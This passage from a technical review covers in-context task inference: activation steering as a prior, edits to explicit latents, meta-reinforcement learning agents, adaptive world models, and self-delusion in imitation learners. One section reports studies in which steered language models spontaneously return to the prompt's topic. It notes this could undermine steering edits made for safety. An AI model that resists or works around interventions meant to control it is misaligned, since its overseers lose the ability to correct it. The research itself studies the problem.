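This is good evidence that the two effects add, but it doesn't establish that steering changes a prior. A fixed amount of extra evidence would shift the log odds in the same way. Bigelow and colleagues describe the steering effect as a change in the prior because the shift should be the same for every input. But Braun and colleagues found that a third of answers moved the wrong way, which a constant positive shift cannot produce. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that the formula fits averages better than individual answers, and averaging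 would hide such reversals.

The formula failed when steering was very strong. Steering worked in only one or a few layers, and one small model, Phi-4-mini, did not respond to it clearly. The study covered only concepts with two alternatives and only one way of making steering vectors.

If steering acts like a prior, enough contrary examples should overcome it. In the regression, moving the prior mean to 2 raised the prediction from 4 to 5, but fifty copies of the original pair would lower it to 4.80, almost the least-squares answer. If the user instead sets the slope itself to 2, it stays at 2 whatever the context contains.

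### When the model returns to the prompt

The context can also counteract an edit during a long answer, because the model reads its own output as it writes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday topics while boosting an unrelated feature from a sparse autoencoder. They set each boost so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance. In 3.8% of trials, Llama 3.3 70B broke off with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and gave a better answer with the boost still active. The smaller models did so in less than 1% of trials. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained such a restart.

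Recovery was often incomplete. In one case, the model was supposed to explain probability but began with standing, sitting and lying down. Its second attempt was mostly about probability but still brought in a law from optics.

Much of this self-correction may be a reaction to the visible text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model an off-topic opening, it also corrected itself in 7–13.5% of cases. But on-topic text explained only about half of the improvement after a correction, so something else was also helping the steered model stay on topic. Adding an instruction to get back on track raised the share of successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. Such recoveries could protect a model against a malicious edit but could also weaken an edit made for safety.

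### Where explicit edits fail

In an explicit model, all information from the examples must pass through the bottleneck, but editing one part of the bottleneck can leave the same information intact in another part. In the one-input regression, the bottleneck had room for both the slope and every example. If it held both, changing the slope would leave examples that still imply the old one, and the prediction function could use either the edited slope or the examples. The Alchemy result suggests that this was not a serious problem in that task.

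The editor also has to know how the encoder stores each value. If it stores the cube of the slope, getting a slope of 2 requires writing 8 into the bottleneck. Writing 2 produces a slope of only 1.26 and a prediction of 3.78 at x = 3. Learning how values are stored requires labelled tasks or a known formula, just as reading the latent does.

Even a correctly placed edit depends on a prediction function that has learned what to do with the new value. The 16-unit multiplication network described earlier shows how this goes wrong:

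| Slope set to | Query x | Correct prediction | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 18 | 7 |

Slopes of 8 and 20 hardly ever occur in training, and the network does not distinguish between them at this query. In the last row, the slope is ordinary but the query is unusual. The edit raises the output from 4.67 to 7, which is still less than half the correct value.

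A model can still work well with an unfamiliar latent. Othello-GPT did as well on impossible boards as on possible ones, probably because each square was still empty, black or white and only the arrangement was new. The hypernetwork of Kobayashi and colleagues also worked with new pairs of familiar modules. But even a perfect latent did not help the transformers of Pruthi and colleagues with new sequences of letter substitutions, so editing the latent could not have helped.

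A parametric model avoids the errors in the table because its formula multiplies any slope by any query. But the accuracy of its edited predictions depends on that formula. If the true relationship is curved, setting the slope to 2 will still give exactly 18 at x = 9, which may be far from the real system's output.

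## Task inference in agents that act

Almost every model discussed so far was given its context, but an agent has to collect its own, because what it observes depends on what it does. Research on this problem is called meta-reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. In meta-reinforcement learning, it trains on many related tasks and must then do well on a new one within a few attempts, called episodes. Here, the context is the history of states, actions and rewards, the query is the current state, and the answer is an action. The task latent z is whatever the agent cannot observe directly, such as the position of a goal or the friction of a floor.

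### Why uncertainty should guide action

Suppose machine A always gives a reward of 0.6, while machine B is equally likely to give 1 every time or 0 every time. With one try left, the agent should choose A, because B gives only 0.5 on average. With ten tries left, it should start with B. If B gives 1, the agent stays with B and collects 10 in total. If B gives 0, the agent switches to A and collects 5.4. The average is 7.7, compared with 6 for choosing A every time.

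An agent that knew only B's expected payout, 0.5, could not work this out, because a machine that is certain to pay 0.5 has the same expected payout and is never worth trying. The agent needs its whole belief, the posterior p(z | D), and the number of tries left. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) that makes the best use of both is called Bayes-optimal. It explores only while the information is expected to increase the total payout. Computing this policy exactly is feasible only for very small tasks, because the computation must consider how every possible action could change the belief.

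### A memory that does the inference

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, trained a recurrent network to approximate such a policy. At each step, the network receives the current state, its last action, the resulting reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode. Its hidden state, which serves as memory, carries over between episodes of the same task and resets when the task changes. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to maximise the total reward over all episodes of a task, so exploring early is worthwhile if it raises later rewards. The training loss has no term for the task latent. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, introduced essentially the same idea at the same time.

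According to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), such a network approximates the Bayes-optimal policy if it is expressive enough and training finds the global optimum. Duan and colleagues tested how close it comes on slot machines with unknown payout probabilities. The table shows the average total reward with 50 machines:

| Pulls | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|
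| 10 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 64.5 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 500 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

Thompson sampling draws one possible payout for each machine from the posterior and pulls the machine with the highest draw. The Gittins index is Bayes-optimal when play never ends and later rewards count for less, though Duan and colleagues had to approximate it. RL² did clearly worse than the index only with 500 pulls. When Duan and colleagues trained the same network to copy the index's choices, it matched the index. The network could therefore represent the better strategy, but reinforcement learning had not produced it.

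Transformers can also learn in context from rewards. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) constructs weights that let a linear-attention transformer run two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, SARSA and actor-critic, on the history in its context. The paper also proves that training to imitate such an algorithm converges to suitable weights if it starts close enough to them. The trained models performed well on small random tasks not used in training.

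### Acting on a sample or on the whole belief

PEARL, which Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, represents the task explicitly as a latent variable, z. Its encoder turns each transition (a state, an action, the reward and the next state) into a normal distribution over z, and multiplies these distributions to get the posterior. The agent draws one z as its guess at the task, acts on it for a whole episode, adds the new experience to the context to update the posterior, and draws again.

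PEARL explores because it draws its latent at random. In one test, a simulated robot had to find a goal on a semicircle and received a reward only near the goal. PEARL began to adapt after about five episodes, but a version with a deterministic latent could not solve the task.

PEARL also needed 20 to 100 times less training experience than earlier methods. Much of this reduction probably came from reusing old experience, which they could not do, rather than from the latent itself. Separating task inference from action made reuse easier, because the policy could train on all stored data while the encoder trained only on recent data. Replacing PEARL's encoder with a recurrent network gave similar final results but slowed training.

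Acting on a single draw can waste tries. With 50 machines and ten pulls, Thompson sampling earned 5.2, while choosing at random earned 5.1. If the first pull pays out, the chance that this machine then gets a higher draw than all 49 untried ones is 2/51, or about 4%, so the agent almost always moves to a new machine, although too few pulls remain to use what it learns. In the two-machine example, an agent that draws a new guess before each try would test B half the time, however many tries are left. It would average 7.5 over ten tries instead of 7.7, and 0.55 on a single try instead of 0.6.

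Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, therefore gave the policy the whole belief, as the means and variances of a normal distribution over z. A recurrent encoder updates this distribution at every step. Training maximises

L = E[ J + λ Σₜ ELBOₜ ]

ELBOₜ = E[ log p(τ | z) ] − KL( q(z | τₜ) ‖ q(z | τₜ₋₁) )

J is the expected total reward, and λ sets the weight of the second part, which is a sum of evidence lower bounds like those used for neural processes. τₜ is the history up to step t, τ is the full history including later steps, and the inner expectation is over z drawn from q(z | τₜ). The KL term penalises changes from the previous step's belief, and the first belief is a standard normal. The remaining term measures how well a decoder predicts states and rewards from z:

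log p(τ | z) = log p(s₀ | z) + Σᵢ [ log p(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, z) + log p(rᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ₊₁, z) ]

The sum includes steps the encoder has not yet received, so z has to represent what the past implies about unvisited states. In practice, Zintgraf and colleagues trained the encoder only to predict, not to increase reward, and trained the policy to use z.

A 5 × 5 grid with a hidden goal illustrates the benefit of Bayes-optimal exploration over posterior sampling. An agent that uses posterior sampling guesses a position, walks straight to it, then guesses another, often crossing cells it has already ruled out. A Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible cells in an efficient order and, from the second episode, does as well as an agent that was told the goal. VariBAD reached that level in the third episode, while posterior sampling needed about six episodes. On four tasks with simulated walking robots,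 only VariBAD and RL² adapted within a single episode, while PEARL performed well only from the third.

### Does training a separate latent earn more reward?

VariBAD achieved higher reward than RL² on one of those robot tasks and learned faster and more stably. In *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021) suspected that such results reflected poorly tuned recurrent networks. They gave separate memories to the policy and the network that estimates future reward, used newer learning algorithms, and tuned the length of history the agent used. Their recurrent agent matched or beat specialised methods in 18 of 21 environments.

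The evidence on task inference was more mixed. The agent matched or beat a later version of VariBAD on that version's three tasks. On three harder tasks from the original VariBAD work, it did better than VariBAD on one and worse on two. Ni and colleagues attribute the two worse results to their learning algorithm, which also did worse on these tasks when nothing was hidden.

Beck, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL*, objected that this study had compared only one task-inference method and had tuned the recurrent agent more heavily. They gave every method the same tuning budget and tested several kinds of task inference, including VariBAD with a hypernetwork. Their own candidate was a recurrent network that outputs the weights of the policy and trains on reward alone. The table compares its final reward with that of the best task-inference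 method tested:

| Environment | What differs between tasks | Recurrent hypernetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Three grid-worlds | position of the goal | higher |
| Two running robots | direction | much higher |
| Running robot | target speed | slightly higher |
| Walking robot | 65 physical parameters | slightly lower |
| MineCraft rooms | final turn, signalled at the start | higher |
| Meta-World | the object and what to do with it | about equal |

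In the last two environments, the recurrent hypernetwork was compared only with VariBAD with a hypernetwork. Most results rest on three training runs per method, so the small differences mean little, but the larger ones are harder to dismiss. One grid-world showed the goal only at the start of each episode. This should have favoured methods that explicitly train the memory to store the goal, but the recurrent hypernetwork still learned fastest. In another grid-world test, adding a task-inference loss to the recurrent hypernetwork's training lowered the reward in every variant.

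These results do not count against bottlenecks, because the hypernetwork, which performed best, has one. Its generated policy sees only the current state, so everything the agent has learned about the task must reach the policy through the generated weights. In that sense the hypernetwork is closer to an explicit model than to a standard transformer. A separate training target for the latent did not help, just as training the encoder to reveal the true latent barely helped Mittal and colleagues' explicit models. The form of the prediction function mattered here too. An ordinary recurrent policy performed poorly, and feeding it the current state a second time closed only part of the gap to the hypernetwork.

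### Unfamiliar dynamics

Most of these comparisons used new tasks from the training distribution. Ni and colleagues also tested their agent on two simulated robots whose density, friction and power lay outside the training range. Its success rate fell from 98.9% to 65.6% on one robot and from 75.7% to 29.9% on the other. For the second robot, cutting the history used in training from 64 steps to 5 raised the success rate outside the training range from 29% to 42%, so a longer memory can reduce success on unfamiliar tasks.

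Recent work on this problem often uses world models, which predict what an action will do and let a planner compare actions before taking one. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Röder, Benad and colleagues, 2025) added an explicit latent for the hidden dynamics. In extrapolation tests, the resulting agent often beat agents that received the true physical parameters. Changing a latent dimension that encoded gravity, the kind of edit an explicit design should allow, also altered the model's predicted futures in physically plausible ways.

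Pinon, Orsini and colleagues (2026), in *LeMémoire*, compress all the transitions an agent has experienced in its current world into 16 numbers. The predictor receives this code and the latest few frames. The table compares planning success with that of test-time training, which adjusts the model's weights as the agent acts. PushT involves pushing an object, Reacher a two-link arm, and Cube moving a cube:

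| Dynamics | PushT: test-time training | PushT: code | Reacher: test-time training | Reacher: code | Cube: test-time training | Cube: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the training range | 55.0% | 86.3% | 51.9% | 80.5% | 87.4% | 86.4% |
| Outside the range | 48.8% | 72.3% | 15.3% | 28.9% | 71.3% | 82.6% |
| Factors never varied in training | 65.0% | 84.5% | 14.7% | 35.7% | 66.2% | 61.4% |
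| Combined shifts | 30.0% | 53.2% | 36.8% | 39.7% | 68.3% | 80.4% |

On PushT, the same model trained on the same worlds without a memory reached only 50% outside the range. The comparison with test-time training is uneven because test-time training discarded its changes after each episode, while the memory kept everything. A version that read only the current episode recovered less than half of the memory's gain. The PushT model had also learned from the true physical parameters of its training worlds, though it kept over two thirds of its gain without them. Extrapolation remained a problem even with the code, and performance on Reacher dropped from 80.5% to 28.9%.

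An implicit world model can adapt too. Yan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Adapt*, built one in which the query attends directly to recorded transitions. They trained it on a grid where a single hidden rule changed how commands moved the agent, and tested it on unseen pairs of rules. Accuracy rose from 31.6% without context to 69.3% with 256 transitions. In a separate set of tests on unseen pairs, they varied the context:

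| Context | Prediction accuracy | Navigation success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 7.7% |
| Right rules, different layout | 69.1% | 40.8% |
| Wrong rules, same layout | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| One transition repeated 256 times | 36.8% | 8.2% |

The model therefore used the effects of actions, not the look of the scene. The last row shows why an agent's choice of actions matters, since 256 copies of one observation help little more than no observations at all.

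Better prediction did not always lead to better control. As Yan and colleagues increased the training compute, the benefit of context for navigation on the grid peaked at 45.9 percentage points and then fell to 26.6, while its benefit for prediction accuracy stayed near its peak. The fall persisted when they replaced the planner's learned scoring with exact distances to the goal. The error of the model's internal predictions on unseen pairs also rose, which suggests overfitting to single rules.

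Neither of these 2026 studies compares an explicit latent with direct attention under equal conditions. They also don't examine exploration. Yan and colleagues collected their context with random actions, and Pinon and colleagues' agent simply remembered what happened while it pursued its goals.

### Mistaking an action for evidence

An agent can also learn by imitating recorded experts rather than learning from reward. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) identified an error that arises when the experts knew the task and the agent does not. A sequence model trained on the recordings correctly learns to treat an expert's actions as evidence of the task. When the model acts for itself, it also treats its own actions as evidence, although it chose them without knowing the task. Ortega and colleagues call the resulting false beliefs self-delusions.

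In one example, a good lever pays out 75% of the time and a bad one 25%. Levers 1 and 2 are equally likely to be the good one. An expert who knows which is which pulls the good lever 90% of the time. A model trained on the expert's records now has to act. It has no information yet about which lever is good, so it picks at random, pulls lever 1 and gets nothing.

If the model treats its own pull as an observation, the two tasks have these weights:

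- **Lever 1 is good:** 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.1125
- **Lever 2 is good:** 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.0375

The model assigns a 75% probability to lever 1 being good, even though lever 1 has just failed. The mistake is in the factors 0.9 and 0.1, which describe how an informed expert would choose. The model's own choice was equally likely in both tasks, so these factors should not be in the calculation. Without them, the weights are 0.5 × 0.25 and 0.5 × 0.75, and the probability that lever 1 is good falls to 25%.

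In the notation of causal inference, the correct belief is p(z | do(a), o) instead of p(z | a, o), where o is the outcome. The do marks an intervention, an action whose cause lies outside the modelled process:

p(z | a, o) ∝ p(z) p(a | z) p(o | z, a)

p(z | do(a), o) ∝ p(z) p(o | z, a)

The error grows if the model keeps pulling lever 1 without reward:

| Probability that lever 1 is good | Action as observation | Action as intervention |
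|---|---|---|
| After the first pull, before its outcome | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| After one failure | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After two failures | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| After three failures | 0.96 | 0.04 |

Ortega and colleagues simulated a similar case with five levers. Their expert pulled the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10%, so even an unrewarded pull doubled the deluded agent's odds that the chosen lever, rather than any given other, was the best. In two of three runs of 20 pulls, that agent settled on a wrong lever. When the agent treated its actions as interventions, it came to favour the best lever in all three runs. Three runs are only an illustration, but the result is unsurprising given how the odds shift with each pull.

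The corrected agent still explores imperfectly. Ortega and colleagues show that it is equivalent to Thompson sampling, since it draws a possible task from its belief and does what the expert would do on that task. An expert who knows the task never needs to explore, so an imitator has no example of efficient exploration to copy. In the two-machine example, the corrected agent would average 7.5, not 7.7.

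The same error can affect language models. They are trained on text by people who had information the model lacks, and their own output then becomes part of their context. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be large only when the rest of the context leaves the task ambiguous.

### Whether an explicit latent makes the correction easier

The false belief can be corrected if the latent has a known meaning and the expert's behaviour is known. After one failure, the false belief has odds of 3 to 1 in favour of lever 1. Dividing these by the expert's odds of pulling that lever, 9 to 1, gives the correct odds of 1 to 3. This is the same operation as dividing out a wrong prior.

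A learned encoder has no such factor to remove. PEARL's encoder has a separate factor for each transition, but each factor combines the action with its outcome. VariBAD's encoder also receives the actions, although its decoder predicts only states and rewards given those actions. If VariBAD were trained on the expert's records, its encoder would learn that the expert's choice of lever helps to predict later rewards, and would then use the agent's own pulls in the same way. VariBAD and RL², which has no explicit latent, avoid this problem because they train on their own behaviour, in which an action reveals nothing about the task beyond what the agent already knew.

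Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy for imitation that also works through the training data. In counterfactual teaching, as they call it, the agent acts for itself during training and its own action enters its memory, while an expert who knows the task states what they would have done. The loss compares the agent's predicted action with the expert's. The method suits either design, but the expert must be present. Recordings alone are generally not enough, because once the agent departs from what the expert did, the recording cannot show what would have happened next in that task.

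A readable latent would at least make the delusion easy to detect. If the belief moves from 0.50 to 0.90 after a pull, before any outcome arrives, the model must be treating the pull as evidence. With an implicit model, a researcher would have to look for the same error in its predictions. After choosing lever 1, a deluded model would assign a payout a probability of 0.70 instead of the correct 0.50.
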